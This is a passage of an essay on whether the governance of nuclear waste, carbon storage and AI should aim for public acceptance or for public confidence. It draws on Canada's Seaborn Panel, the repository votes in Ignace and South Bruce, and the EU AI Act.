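# Public Acceptance or Public Confidence: What the Governance of Risky Technologies Should Aim For

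## What acceptance, trust and confidence mean

Some technologies benefit many people while putting some of them in danger. Nuclear power stations, stores for radioactive waste and underground reservoirs for captured carbon dioxide are standard examples. Companies build and run them, regulators oversee the companies, and governments decide whether they go ahead. Since the 1970s, officials and scholars have disagreed about whether all three need public acceptance or public confidence. Public acceptance means people's support for a technology or a particular project, or at least their willingness to tolerate it. Public confidence means people's expectation, based on performance and safeguards, that developers and regulators will do their jobs. The disagreement now extends to artificial intelligence.

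Acceptance concerns a technology, while confidence concerns the people who run and supervise it. In everyday speech, people often do not distinguish the two.

### How governments came to care

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, published an article in *Science* called "Social Benefit versus Technological Risk". He wanted to infer how much risk a society will accept from the risks it already tolerates. Analysts came to call this method "revealed preferences". They treat past decisions and accident records as evidence of how a society has balanced danger against benefit. Starr counted four deaths a year from conventional electricity for every million-kilowatt power station. He assumed that society had in practice accepted this number of deaths in exchange for the electricity, and he used it as a yardstick for nuclear plants. By that reasoning,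 the public had already shown that it would accept the risk from a nuclear station that killed fewer people.

The argument is weakest where it infers a bargain from the record. Customers who bought electricity in the 1960s may never have heard of the death count, and they had no safer supply to switch to. Their behaviour shows at most that they put up with the deaths. It does not show whether they would have agreed to them if asked, or whether they should have. In *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, Cole and Withey (1981) reviewed the psychology, sociology and political science of the subject and doubted that anyone could identify a "socially acceptable" threshold of risk.

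*Consigning Technology Acceptance to History. Introduction* (Zimmer, 2026) traces how Western governments learned from conflicts in the 1970s and 1980s, above all over nuclear energy, that they could no longer take public acceptance for granted. Researchers had earlier used "acceptance" mostly to mean adoption, as in an early study that measured how many farmers had taken up hybrid seed corn. In the 1970s the word came to mean an attitude, and a lack of acceptance became a problem for ministers. The 1982 G7 summit at Versailles started a research project on public acceptance of new technologies, which was meant to stimulate Western economies.

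Zimmer recounts that critics objected to the word "acceptance" from the start because it implies that saying yes is the normal response, that the public's role is passive, and that hesitation is a fault to correct. In *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, the philosopher Taebi (2016) similarly criticizes proposals to ease the introduction of new technologies with marketing methods, because their proponents stop asking why people reject a technology and ask only how to persuade them.

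### Acceptance, acceptability and consent

Acceptance describes how people respond to a technology. Taebi counts a community as accepting a technology even if it merely tolerates it. *Nuclear energy acceptance in Poland* uses a fuller definition from Upham and colleagues, in which acceptance is an attitude or behavioural response among the lay public of a given country, region or town. Behaviour is hard to observe for nuclear energy because the average person neither uses it directly nor invests in it, so researchers turn to opinion surveys. Responses can also differ between local and wider publics. Taebi points to local communities that fought wind parks while the wider public endorsed wind energy, so a claim of "public acceptance" is unclear unless it specifies which public.

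Acceptability is a judgement about whether people ought to accept a risk, by some stated standard. The standard might be a limit on expected deaths, a fair division of burdens and benefits, or a duty to later generations. Lettang's *Technology Acceptance from Above and Below* describes how West German policy experts argued over one such standard, "social compatibility", from 1976 onwards. People may accept a risk that is not acceptable, as when a poor district welcomes a waste store in return for compensation that a fair-minded outsider would call a bribe. They may also reject an acceptable risk, as when a rich district refuses a facility that passes every test. Starr's method could not detect either case because it in effect derived acceptability from acceptance.

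Consent is the act of explicitly agreeing to bear a risk when one could have refused. It is given by the people who will bear the risk or by their representatives. The model comes from medicine, where a patient who refuses an operation does not have it, and it works badly for power stations. Taebi cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's objection that informed consent gives each individual a veto, which cannot realistically be given to everyone an engineering project affects. The Aarhus Convention, a treaty on environmental rights, gives the public access to information and a part in decisions, but no right of refusal.

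One way around the difficulty is to ask a community to consent as a body. In *Social Distrust*, a paper for the commission that was rethinking American nuclear waste policy, Tuler and Kasperson (2010) discuss consent by a municipality, county, state or Tribe. They ask whether the agreement of local officials is enough or a referendum is needed, how much time and money the community gets to investigate the site for itself, and whether an early expression of interest might create pressure against second thoughts. If a community can no longer withdraw in practice, its agreement is closer to acceptance than to consent.

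A case from Louisiana, which Taebi takes from Wigley and Shrader-Frechette, illustrates the differences between acceptance, consent and acceptability. A company asked local communities to nominate sites for a "chemical facility", and they did. The company did not tell them that the plant would enrich uranium, which carries radiological risks, and it gave them no quantitative estimate of the danger. It also consulted communities some way off but not the people who lived closest. Nominating sites was acceptance of a sort, but it was not consent, because the communities did not know what they were agreeing to and the nearest residents had no chance to refuse. Without a quantitative risk estimate, nobody could properly judge whether the plant was acceptable.

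### Trust, confidence and trustworthiness

Researchers who study attitudes to the people in charge often separate trust from confidence, usually citing *Test of a Trust and Confidence Model in the Applied Context* (Siegrist, Earle and Gutscher, 2003). In this model, trust rests on similar values. A person compares the values that matter to her at the moment with those she attributes to a company or an official, and if they match, she expects them to act as she would. Confidence is an expectation she forms from the company's past performance. Both make her more willing to cooperate, which in the paper's Swiss study meant accepting electromagnetic fields in the neighbourhood.

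Suppose two people live near a nuclear plant. The first has nothing in common with its managers, but she has confidence in the plant because it has run for thirty years without a serious accident and she expects the next year to go the same way. The second knows nothing of the plant's record but trusts its new director because he seems to care about the valley as much as its residents do. A run of failed safety inspections would damage the first person's confidence, while a memo in which the director put profit above safety would destroy the second person's trust even if nothing at the plant had ever gone wrong.

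*Perception of risk* (Siegrist, Gutscher and Earle, 2005), a later paper by the same three researchers, treats trust and confidence as general dispositions. General trust is the belief that one can rely on other people. General confidence is the conviction that everything is under control and uncertainty is low. On this reading, confidence need not involve a person, and someone can have it in a procedure or a machine.

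The two attitudes may also affect each other. Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2008), in *Trust in motives, trust in competence*, explain that in the model, trust can affect how people interpret evidence about performance, so those who trust an adviser's motives may judge a poor result less harshly. Their own experiment found no sign of this effect. If it does occur, two people who differ in trust can read the same accident report and reach different levels of confidence.

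Earle (2010), in *Trust in Risk Management*, takes a broader view of confidence, which can rest on the other party's past behaviour, on constraints on its future behaviour, or on both. This matters for new technologies because a company with a short record may still earn some confidence if law, contract or inspection leaves it little room to behave badly.

Researchers do not use "trust" and "confidence" consistently. Twyman and colleagues use "trust in competence" for what Siegrist and his co-authors call confidence. Tuler and Kasperson use "social trust" for both attitudes together and leave open whether the two are sharply distinct because, they argue, waste management needs both. In *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe (2020) asked Americans how much "confidence" they had in various institutions and reported the answers as levels of trust.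 Maxim, Mazzocchi and colleagues (2021) reviewed the literature for the European Union's food safety regulators in *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* and found no consistent definition of either term. Anyone who compares two surveys of "trust" therefore has to check the wording of the questions. In the narrower sense, trust is a willingness to rely on others because one believes they share one's values or mean well.

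Trustworthiness differs from both. Tuler and Kasperson describe trust as an attitude towards others and trustworthiness as a property of those others. An institution's trustworthiness is its actual competence, honesty and reliability, regardless of public opinion. A negligent regulator may be more widely admired than a careful one, and an opinion poll measures only the admiration. Confidence is warranted when it matches the evidence of trustworthiness. Residents can therefore have too much confidence in a badly run plant nearby, or too little in one that is well run and well inspected.

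### What confidence is about

Three things most directly affect whether the public will be harmed, and what happens if it is. One is the developer's competence, its proven ability to build and run the technology safely and to respond well when something fails. Tuler and Kasperson include the ability to recognise the limits of one's own knowledge in technical competence. They allow that a competent institution will sometimes be wrong, and think it loses public trust through consistent failure.

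Financial responsibility is a developer's legal duty to pay for the harm it causes, together with its actual ability to pay, through assets, insurance or a shared fund. A company with assets of $100 million and no insurance might run a plant that could cause $10 billion in damage. An accident costing $100 million would ruin the company, and a larger one would cost its owners no more. Liability therefore gives them no financial reason to spend money on preventing damage beyond $100 million. Such a company is called judgment-proof because it cannot pay the damages a court could award, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it too little.

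The last is regulatory vigilance, which means a regulator's independence, expertise, access and readiness to act against those it oversees. It is needed because the public is the principal in what economists call a principal-agent relationship, where one party (the agent) acts on behalf of another (the principal) and knows more than the principal does. Tuler and Kasperson point out that the principal has to rely on information the agent supplies and can only partly monitor the agent. A regulator does some of the monitoring that citizens cannot do themselves.

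Competence fits the idea of a past record, while liability and inspection look like Earle's constraints on future behaviour. Vigilance fits neither as neatly. *Tangled Webs of Trust* (Hawkins, 2024), a study of public attitudes to fracking and its regulation in England, separates the perceived ability to protect the public from the perceived willingness to do so, and places independence and commitment under willingness. A citizen who asks whether an inspector would really shut down a plant is asking partly about the inspector's motives, so the judgement involves trust even where confidence is the aim. But Tuler and Kasperson observe that independent monitoring can give people confidence in a process without giving them trust in those who run it.

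### Four combinations

Acceptance and confidence can occur together, separately or not at all, and nuclear power supplies an example of each.

Neighbours of the plant at Oldbury-on-Severn, in the west of England, probably both accepted it and had confidence in it. Zimmer summarises Christian Götter's research on the Central Electricity Generating Board, which from the late 1950s worked for decades to show the neighbours that it was accountable and transparent, and to make the plant familiar to them. Götter concludes that these everyday practices produced and maintained acceptance. He worked from local newspapers, so the neighbours' confidence is an inference from the kind of reassurance the Board offered.

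Across Britain as a whole, surveys consistently find that the public distrusts nuclear power and wants strong regulation, according to *Understanding the Societal Challenges Facing Nuclear Power* (2022), the proceedings of a National Academies workshop. Yet the psychologist Nick Pidgeon also finds what he calls "reluctant acceptance". The term covers people who want the electricity but doubt the operator.

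People can have confidence in a regulator without accepting a project it oversees, most clearly when their objection has nothing to do with safety. Waste organisations in several European countries have explored a shared repository for nuclear waste. Taebi grants that it could offer better geology and leave fewer dangerous sites for later generations, but argues that it would also make one nation take another's waste, perhaps because the host is poorer. A citizen of the host country could oppose the repository as unjust and still think her nuclear regulator is excellent. That position is coherent, though the example does not show how many people hold it.

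In Tuler and Kasperson's account, Congress abandoned the search for a nuclear waste site in the eastern half of the United States, and the federal government tried to coerce Nevada into taking the waste when it could have negotiated. Officials also failed to set clear regulatory criteria in advance and treated the public's concerns as irrational. In polls, majorities trusted neither the Department of Energy, which was responsible for the waste, nor the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

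The two attitudes can still be related. Zhang and Dafoe cite research in which people who trusted scientists and regulators were more accepting of genetically modified food. But in their own 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, trust in the institutions that develop and manage AI did not predict support for developing it.

### The question in dispute

Acceptance and confidence don't always rise and fall together, so it matters which one the people who govern a hazardous technology seek from the public. A minister who wants acceptance can regard the British public's reluctant acceptance as good enough, while one who wants confidence has to treat the same survey result as a warning.

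Governance could aim for public acceptance. The people who live with a technology should have a say in whether it goes ahead, and a project they will not tolerate is likely to fail whatever its engineers think.

A rival view is that governance should aim for public confidence. Most citizens cannot check a reactor design, and they need not like reactors. They can reasonably ask whether the developer has shown that it is competent, whether it could pay for an accident, and whether the regulator is monitoring the developer.

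The remaining answer, which owes much to the philosopher Onora O'Neill, is that those who govern risky technologies should try to deserve trust instead of trying to produce a particular public attitude. Its supporters also welcome organised distrust, meaning watchdogs, independent experts and local critics with the standing and information to expose failures by those who govern.

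## The case for public acceptance as the goal

In 2010 sixteen researchers criticised a White House panel on radioactive waste for concentrating on technology and neglecting public mistrust. According to *Experts say federal nuclear waste panel overlooks public mistrust* (2010), they wrote in *Science* that technical analyses "will not and arguably should not carry the day" unless they address the public's concerns. That sentence contains two arguments for making public acceptance the goal, a practical prediction that projects without support fail and a moral claim that people who bear a risk are entitled to refuse it.

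### The moral argument and the practical argument

The moral argument starts from the fact that a hazardous project often benefits some people and endangers others. For example, a city may use a power plant's electricity while a distant town gets the waste. Even if the total benefit far exceeds the expected harm, the town can fairly object that most of the benefit goes elsewhere. A low probability of harm does not remove the need for the town's consent, just as a surgeon needs a patient's consent even for a very safe operation.

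The Anishinabek Nation (2026), a political organisation of First Nations in Ontario, used this argument against a plan to bury Canada's used reactor fuel in the north-west of the province. It noted that most users of nuclear electricity live in the south. It also cited Article 29 of the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which requires states to ensure that nobody stores hazardous materials on Indigenous lands without free, prior and informed consent. The organisation said it did not consent to the waste being transported through its territory.

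The practical argument for seeking public acceptance is that projects have failed or been delayed without it. In the late 1990s, Physics World reported that local protests had stopped the British company Nirex from moving radioactive waste to a deep repository at Sellafield. A House of Lords committee concluded that the industry had tried to force its plans on people, and called for a policy "with which the public is broadly content". The National Academies' *Management of High-Level Waste* recounts that the German government delayed its decision on a repository at Gorleben, where a nearby store for spent fuel faced intense opposition. The National Research Council's *Disposition of High-Level Waste and Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2001) identified lack of public support and confidence as the main limit on the progress of national waste programmes.

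This evidence is weaker than it looks. The National Research Council grouped support and confidence together, so its finding does not show that acceptance was what was missing. Some projects also advance over the objections of people nearby. nuclear-news' *Canada* (2026) reports that Canada's Federal Court of Appeal upheld the regulator's approval of a shallow waste facility near Chalk River and ruled that the regulator had no expanded duty to consult the Kebaowek First Nation about it. The history supports a more modest claim, that determined opposition makes a project slower, more expensive and less likely to succeed.

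The practical and moral arguments lead to different conclusions when opponents are weak. If a government could quickly build a repository beside a poor and isolated community, it would have little practical reason to ask permission, but the moral argument would still apply in full. Under the practical argument, the people who matter most are those who can obstruct a project, such as landowners with good lawyers, whether or not they face much danger. Acceptance that a company wins by misleading people would also be good enough, provided they don't find out.

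Mining companies make their own version of the practical argument using the term "social licence to operate", which spread through the industry in the late 1990s. It means the continuing acceptance of a company's activities by local people and others with a stake in them. The licence is informal, and a company can hold every legal permit without having it. People withdraw it through protests, blockades or political pressure. Unlike a single vote, the idea allows for acceptance to change over time, since people who accept a mine in its first year may not accept it after a spill in its tenth. But it doesn't specify who may grant the licence or how a company would know that it had one, and an executive worried about delays will tend to decide both by considering who can cause delays.

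### The Seaborn Panel

Canada's attempt to bury its nuclear waste has involved both arguments for almost fifty years. In 1978 the governments of Canada and Ontario directed Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, to develop a method of deep geological disposal. In 1981 they decided that no site would be selected until the concept had gone through a full public hearing and both governments had approved it. In 1989 the federal government appointed an independent panel, which became known as the Seaborn Panel after its chairman, Blair Seaborn.

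AECL proposed to seal used fuel in containers designed to last at least 500 years and place them 500 to 1,000 metres down in the hard rock of the Canadian Shield. Workers would then fill and seal the rooms and tunnels, so safety would no longer depend on anyone watching the site. By early 1996 the company had spent $575 million on the research. The panel held hearings in 16 communities and heard 531 registered speakers.

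The Environmental Assessment Panel's *Panel Report* (1998) concluded that, from a technical perspective, AECL had "on balance" adequately demonstrated the safety of its concept for this early stage of development, but that it had not done so from a social perspective.

The technical conclusion drew on about 40,000 computer simulations of how radioactive material might escape over 10,000 years. The average result was more than five million times below the regulatory limit, and the worst single run was about 1,350 times below it. The panel's scientific advisers called the method behind these numbers unreliable, but they thought that several barriers together would provide the required margin of safety and recommended that the search for a site begin.

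For its social conclusion, the panel used the same seven safety criteria, among them robustness, realistic modelling and flexibility, but gave more weight to what would happen if the experts were wrong. The regulator required calculations for only 10,000 years, yet AECL's estimated dose was still rising after 100,000. The company had not sought wide public input on which accidents to study or considered the particular health risks to Aboriginal people. Many participants thought a site people could monitor was safer than one sealed and left. Several of these objections concern the safety case itself and could be shared by an engineer, so "social safety" in the panel's sense meant more than how safe people felt.

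The panel then set six criteria for acceptability. A concept for managing the waste had to:

- have broad public support;
- be safe from both a technical and a social perspective;
- come from a sound ethical and social assessment framework;
- have the support of Aboriginal people;
- emerge from a comparison with the risks, costs and benefits of other options;
- have a stable and trustworthy proponent and a trustworthy regulator.

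The panel made broad public support its "umbrella" criterion and treated the other five as more detailed components of it. Whether people should accept the concept therefore depended largely on whether they did accept it. The panel's practical reason was that nobody could carry out such a plan without the public's consent and co-operation. It also thought it unethical to ask people to accept one approach without telling them about the alternatives, and it wanted a host community to consent freely, without undue economic pressure. The panel treated public confidence as a means to acceptance. It called a high degree of confidence in the responsible agency a prerequisite, and doubted that AECL or the utility Ontario Hydro had it.

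To judge whether there was broad support, the panel looked for support from an informed public, particularly people who had taken part in the review and residents of the area where a site might be, and for a clear plan for public participation and decision-making. It set no percentage. One speaker counted 144 presentations since mid-January 1997 that rejected AECL's proposal or expressed grave doubts about it. The Risk Assessment Society, however, had told the panel a month earlier that the speakers came from the extremes and did not represent Canadian opinion. The panel conceded that it could not tell how representative they were. It therefore found only that AECL had not demonstrated broad support, and that enough people were opposed to make it unwise to proceed. It had firmer evidence on Aboriginal opinion, including 20 resolutions by associations and band councils against disposal and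 transport in treaty areas.

The panel recommended creating a waste agency independent of AECL and the utilities, and comparing the options. It advised against searching for a site until an approach had broad public acceptance. The agency would then have to demonstrate acceptance again for a particular site and design.

### The government's reply

The federal government responded in December 1998. Under the plan in Natural Resources Canada's *Goodale Announces Government Response to Panel on Nuclear Fuel Waste* (1998), the producers and owners of the waste would set up and pay for a separate organisation to manage it. They would also create a dedicated fund, and the federal government would oversee the work. The announcement summarised the panel's findings: AECL's concept was technically safe but lacked broad public support.

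That summary left out the panel's second conclusion about safety. Lois Wilson, a panel member and by then a senator, complained about the omission in May 1999. In the Senate of Canada's *Proceedings of the Standing Senate Committee on Energy* (1999), she said the panel had been divided on safety and had agreed unanimously only that the concept lacked the required acceptability. Some members had not been convinced that it was even technically safe. She and two colleagues would have written a minority report if they had expected others to ignore the disagreement. She said the media coverage gave the impression that "all we had to do was to tell the public that it was safe".

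Wilson's complaint is well founded, since the panel's published conclusions contain the words the government dropped. The omission matters because a government that thinks experts have settled the question of safety may see opposition as a communications problem, when it has to fill any real gaps critics have found in the safety case before it can properly ask anyone to agree. Wilson listed about 95 shortcomings reviewers had identified, and said that the reply contained no commitment to set priorities among them or involve the public in correcting them.

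### The search for a willing host

The utilities set up the Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO) in 2002, and it began looking for a site in 2010. It used consent-based siting, in which a developer considers only places where a community has expressed interest and builds only where the hosts are informed and willing. Tuler and Kasperson advised the commission on American nuclear waste, which recommended a similar approach for the United States in 2012. In Canada, 22 communities came forward, and from 2020 the work centred on two areas in Ontario, according to the NWMO's *The Nuclear Waste Management Organization selects site for Canada's deep geological repository* (2024). Each area had a municipality and a First Nation whose agreement the NWMO wanted.

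In the north-west these were the Township of Ignace and Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation. Ignace hired the consulting firm With Chéla Inc. to find out what its residents wanted, and the firm's *Ignace Willingness Study Final Report* (2024) gives the results of an online vote in April 2024. Anyone aged 16 or over who lived or owned property there could register. In the south, the Municipality of South Bruce held a referendum in October, and Simply Voting's *Unofficial Results* (2024) gives the count.

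| | Ignace | South Bruce |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 495 (77.3%) | 1,604 (51.2%) |
| No | 133 (20.8%) | 1,526 (48.8%) |
| Abstained or declined the ballot | 12 | 8 |
| People eligible to vote | about 1,035 | 4,525 |
| Yes votes as a share of those eligible | about 48% | about 35% |

After the vote, the Ignace council passed a unanimous resolution on 10 July (World Nuclear News, *Canadian town declares willingness to host repository*). South Bruce's result was legally binding (American Nuclear Society, *South Bruce votes yes on hosting Canadian repository*).

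In November, Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation (2024) announced that its members had also voted yes. It gave no figures, though its chief told NWOnewswatch that the share in favour was higher than in Ignace. The Nation stated that the vote did "not signify approval of the project", only willingness to begin detailed environmental and technical assessment. The Nation would also run its own regulatory process, which the NWMO accepted.

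Ten days later the NWMO chose the north-western site. Its spokesman told The Narwhal that both sites were technically suitable, but that the organisation "didn't see a path to an agreement with Saugeen Ojibway Nation", the First Nation in the southern area. Saugeen Ojibway Nation was still deciding and had not refused. This is good evidence that the need for consent influenced the choice, because the southern municipality had already said yes and the geology was adequate.

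Events since then have made it less clear what the northern hosts can still refuse. In June 2026 the federal government said it might list the repository as a project of national interest, which would consolidate permits and shift regulators' attention from whether the project should go ahead to how. Opponents argued in a statement published by Wawa-news, *Federal Initiative to Fast-Track Approvals for Deep Geological Repository* (2026), that this would guarantee approval and probably end the full impact assessment. Hutka (2026), in *Ottawa Flags Ignace Nuclear-Waste Repository as Possible National-Interest Project*, reported the formal notice that September. If the government does decide in advance that the project should go ahead, Wabigoon Lake's members will have voted for an assessment whose federal part can no longer stop it. The Nation could then refuse mainly through its own process,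 and it is uncertain how much force that process would have against a federal designation.

### Winning acceptance and manufacturing it

A developer can seek acceptance by changing the project or by changing people's minds about it. William Leiss, a Canadian scholar of risk, told the Seaborn Panel at its hearings that no one could judge the acceptability of deep disposal by itself. He said a credible decision required setting all the technically sound options side by side, so that people could see which did better on each criterion. On this view, acceptance comes after the comparison, which may lead to an option other than deep disposal.

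Leiss and Patricia Larkin later described how carbon storage projects could reach public acceptability, and they used "acceptability" and "acceptance" almost interchangeably. The two often coincide when the process is good. If residents understand the chance of a leak, have compared the alternatives and then agree, their agreement is some evidence that they ought to accept the risk. Without those conditions it is much weaker evidence, and an author who treats the words as synonyms can conclude that the risk is acceptable because residents agreed, without showing that the conditions were met.

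Japan's nuclear industry took the contrasting approach. Its managers and officials borrowed the English phrase "public acceptance", shortened it to "PA", and used it for campaigns to win people over. In the early 1990s a state nuclear corporation produced a cartoon in which a cheerful character named Pluto-kun reassured viewers about plutonium, and a boy drank some without harm. Daniel Aldrich's *Site Fights* (2008) describes the wider effort, which included school materials, plant tours and subsidies for host communities. Such campaigns assume that the public is afraid because it does not know the facts. Sometimes that is true, and correcting a false belief about radiation helps the people who hold it. But the assumption also gives officials an excuse not to ask whether a critic is right.

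The Japanese case suggests an objection to acceptance as a goal. An agency that has to raise approval can often do so more cheaply through advertising than through better engineering. Defenders of the moral argument can answer that they aren't asking for this kind of acceptance. Consent requires an honest account of the dangers, including the worst cases, as well as independent advice and a real chance to refuse. One test is whether people would still agree if they learned how the developer had obtained their agreement. The Louisiana communities that nominated sites for a "chemical facility" would probably have felt cheated on learning that it was to enrich uranium. Defenders of the practical argument can say that deception tends to come out and cause a backlash, but this is a weaker answer because it doesn't apply when the deception stays hidden.

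### Acceptance of artificial intelligence

The clearest demand for public acceptance of AI is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks. Superintelligence here means AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing it until there is both "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably.

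Like the Seaborn Panel, the statement requires both expert agreement on safety and the public's agreement. Requiring both gives some protection against manufactured acceptance, because a successful advertising campaign would satisfy only the second condition. The signatories did not specify whose buy-in they meant, how to establish it, or what would count as strong. The omission is understandable in a very short statement meant to gather signatures from people who disagree about much else, but a government that adopted the condition would have to answer these questions.

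The European Union has taken up a version of the practical argument. In its 2020 white paper on AI, the European Commission named lack of trust as a main factor holding back wider use. One stated purpose of the AI Act of 2024 is to promote the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI. The reasoning is that regulation will make AI safer, safer AI will earn trust, and people who trust AI will use it. Acceptance here means adoption, as it did in the early research on hybrid seed corn. Adoption requires much less than consent, since a person may use an AI system when her employer or bank leaves her no alternative.

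Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt criticised this approach in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024), arguing that the Act conflates the trustworthiness of AI with the acceptability of its risks. After reviewing research on trust in public institutions' use of AI, they concluded that the EU's idea of trust was too simple and that it was uncertain whether the EU could engineer trust among citizens. Suppose a welfare office uses a fraud-detection program that meets every legal requirement. One claimant may still distrust the program because she has good reason to distrust the office, while another may trust it far more than its error rate justifies. Laux and his co-authors warned of this kind of mismatch between trust and trustworthiness, which higher uptake would not reveal.

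The EU's defenders can reply that legislators have to regulate something they can specify, and that limits on risk are easier to write into law than trustworthiness. This is a reasonable defence of the rules, but it gives less support to the prediction that they will lead to trust and uptake.

### Whose acceptance, and how much

The votes in Ignace and South Bruce measured the views of two municipalities, and opponents said Ignace was the wrong one to ask. A statement in NetNewsLedger's *We the Nuclear Free North Commentary* objected that the township is some distance from the site and has no jurisdiction over it, while other communities are closer or downstream. The chiefs of Grand Council Treaty #3, which governs the treaty territory containing the site, unanimously opposed the project in October 2024. Their Grand Chief, Francis Kavanaugh, wrote to the prime minister in June 2026 to demand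 meaningful consultation, according to Wawa-news' *WTNFN Expresses Support for Grand Council Treaty #3* (2026). The nearby city of Dryden voted that October to oppose the national-interest listing, nuclear-news reported. Speak, Sinclair and Bernauer (2026) argued in *Ontario's proposed nuclear waste repository must obtain consent* that all affected First Nations must agree.

Seeking consent from more of the people affected makes the moral claim more complete, but it also makes the project harder to approve. If every community on a transport route had a veto, the waste might never be moved. It would then remain beside the reactors, where it puts other people at risk who have never voted on it either. Wilson told the Senate of Canada committee that the panel had heard the waste could stay there safely for a century. That makes refusal less risky, but someone still bears some risk whichever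 way the decision goes.

Defenders of consent usually answer that people should have influence in proportion to their exposure. The host community would get a veto, towns along the route would get a say over how and when the waste travels, and the country as a whole would decide on the general approach. This arrangement is sensible, and close to the Seaborn Panel's idea of separate decisions on the concept and the site. But someone still has to draw the boundaries, and that person can influence the result. For example, a boundary that includes Ignace and excludes Dryden produces a willing region, but a different boundary might not.

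The required share of votes raises a similar problem. In South Bruce 78 votes separated the two sides, so 40 people could have reversed the result by changing their minds. Global News' *Mayor didn't expect tight result in Ontario community vote* reported that the mayor said it was time to heal the community's fractures. In an election a narrow majority is enough, partly because voters can change the government a few years later. The NWMO expects a repository project to last 175 years, and the waste stays dangerous for far longer, which is an argument for requiring more than a bare majority. But a two-thirds threshold would let a minority keep jobs and investment from neighbours who want them, and would leave the waste with some other community.

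The moral argument for public acceptance does not establish what percentage of people must agree. If each person who bears a risk may refuse it, even the 133 people who voted no in Ignace have a complaint. Defenders therefore have to base their case on collective self-government, in which a minority accepts losing a fair vote, rather than on individual consent. The anthropologist Steve Rayner and the economist Robin Cantor observed in 1987 that groups also differ over what procedure counts as consent. The best available remedy is to agree on the rule before the vote and to let people vote again at later stages, while a no can still stop the work. Wabigoon Lake had that advantage because it decided in steps. But as the campaign group Voice of Women told the Seaborn Panel, abandoning a project becomes less likely with every milestone and every dollar spent.

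### Payment and dependence

According to The Narwhal, South Bruce will receive $8 million for taking part in the consultations and being willing to host the repository, even though it will be built elsewhere. The host communities expect decades of jobs and investment. Critics of such arrangements say a poor town cannot freely turn down that much money. Aldrich's account of Japan suggests a further danger, that a town whose budget depends on nuclear subsidies will find it hard to object to the next reactor.

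Payment doesn't always invalidate consent. People accept money for dangerous work, and few would call it fairer to ask a town to take a nation's waste for nothing. Compensation also gives some of the benefit to those who bear the risk, which partly addresses the moral objection. Communities can still resist an offer. Wilson recalled that the Meadow Lake First Nation in Saskatchewan first saw the waste as a way to make money but later changed its mind.

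Defenders can therefore distinguish compensation from pressure. A payment is compensation if the town has other prospects and would get its schools and clinic repaired whatever it answered, but it is pressure if the town must take the waste to keep its clinic open. Money for independent experts, paid regardless of the answer, helps residents decide, while money paid only after a yes gives them a reason to stop asking questions. The South Bruce payment is a mixed case by this standard, because it rewarded both participation and willingness.

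### When everyone bears the risk

Consent-based siting works, to the extent that it does, because a nuclear waste repository has a location. Communities can volunteer to host it, and a developer that is refused in one place can try another. An AI system that might endanger people everywhere has no host community. If American voters approved its development, people in Kenya or Peru would face the same danger without having voted, and they could not avoid it by moving.

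Asking every person in the world is impossible, and almost nothing would get unanimous agreement. Some defenders reply that representatives can consent on behalf of those they represent, as governments do when they sign treaties. But a treaty among the major powers would still leave out many of those at risk, and some governments have only a weak claim to speak for their people. An opinion poll could include people whose governments don't represent them, but respondents are not making a decision, and many will have thought about the subject for only a few minutes.

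A second reply is that development should stay prohibited while consent is missing, as the superintelligence statement proposes. This places the burden on those who want to impose the risk. It is more plausible for AI than for nuclear waste, because the waste already exists and has to go somewhere, while nobody has to build superintelligence. However, people who might have benefited from the technology, for example through a cure for a disease they already have, did not consent to the delay. A defender of the prohibition has to argue that these people have a weaker complaint about losing a possible benefit than others would have about having their lives endangered. That view is common in ethics, and it is most convincing when the danger is grave and irreversible and the benefit would still be possible after waiting.

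## The case for confidence in developers and regulators

People need less technical knowledge to have confidence in developers and regulators than to consent to a technology. Few can assess a reactor design or an AI model, but most can form a sensible opinion about whether those in charge are competent, accountable and subject to oversight. A regulator that tries to make people accept a technology becomes its promoter, which gives the public less reason to believe the regulator's findings. Developers and regulators should therefore try to earn the public's confidence in them and leave people free to dislike the technology.

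### Judging the people in charge

Lay people and experts often disagree about which technologies are dangerous. In a speech printed in Nuclear Plant Journal (2016), a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, cited survey results from a book by Justice Stephen Breyer. Two groups of lay people ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk, while experts ranked it twentieth out of 30, behind smoking, handguns and food preservatives.

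Officials have often concluded from such results that the public needs educating. The psychologist Slovic's *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* describes conflicts over risk as a side effect of participatory democracy, made worse by technological and social changes that destroy trust, and rejects the idea that ignorance or irrationality causes them. Kasperson's *Acceptability of human risk* (1983) argues that debates about levels of risk are often really about whether the institutions managing the risks are adequate. If so, a more precise estimate of the chance of a meltdown will not settle an argument about a reactor, because many of the people arguing distrust the company that runs it.

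Chauncey Starr, who in 1969 had tried to infer acceptable levels of risk from accident statistics, came to a similar view. In "Risk Management, Assessment, and Acceptability" (*Risk Analysis*, 1985), he argued that public acceptance of a risk depends more on confidence in how it is managed than on estimates of its probability and consequences. Starr valued confidence as a way to gain acceptance, but his claim also supports those who want confidence for its own sake, since it implies that people respond mostly to the quality of management.

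It is less certain whether people can judge managers much better than they can judge reactors. Without knowing any physics, a resident can find out how many violations the inspectors recorded, whether the company carries insurance, or whether an engineer who reported a defect kept her job. A clean accident record is much less informative. Suppose one plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident each year and another has a 1 in 100 chance. The safer plant has about a 97% chance of running for thirty years without such an accident, but the other still has about a 74% chance. A neighbour therefore can't infer much from thirty years without a serious accident about which plant she lives beside. She has to rely on evidence about smaller failures, and usually on a regulator to collect it.

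In a speech published in Environmental Law Reporter (1984), William Ruckelshaus, who ran the US Environmental Protection Agency, said a complex democracy needs a public agency to act as the guardian of the facts. He said an agency that protects public health without the public's trust "might as well close its doors". For example, a regulator that tells a town its water is safe after a leak has achieved little if nobody will drink it.

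### What the Energy Department had to do

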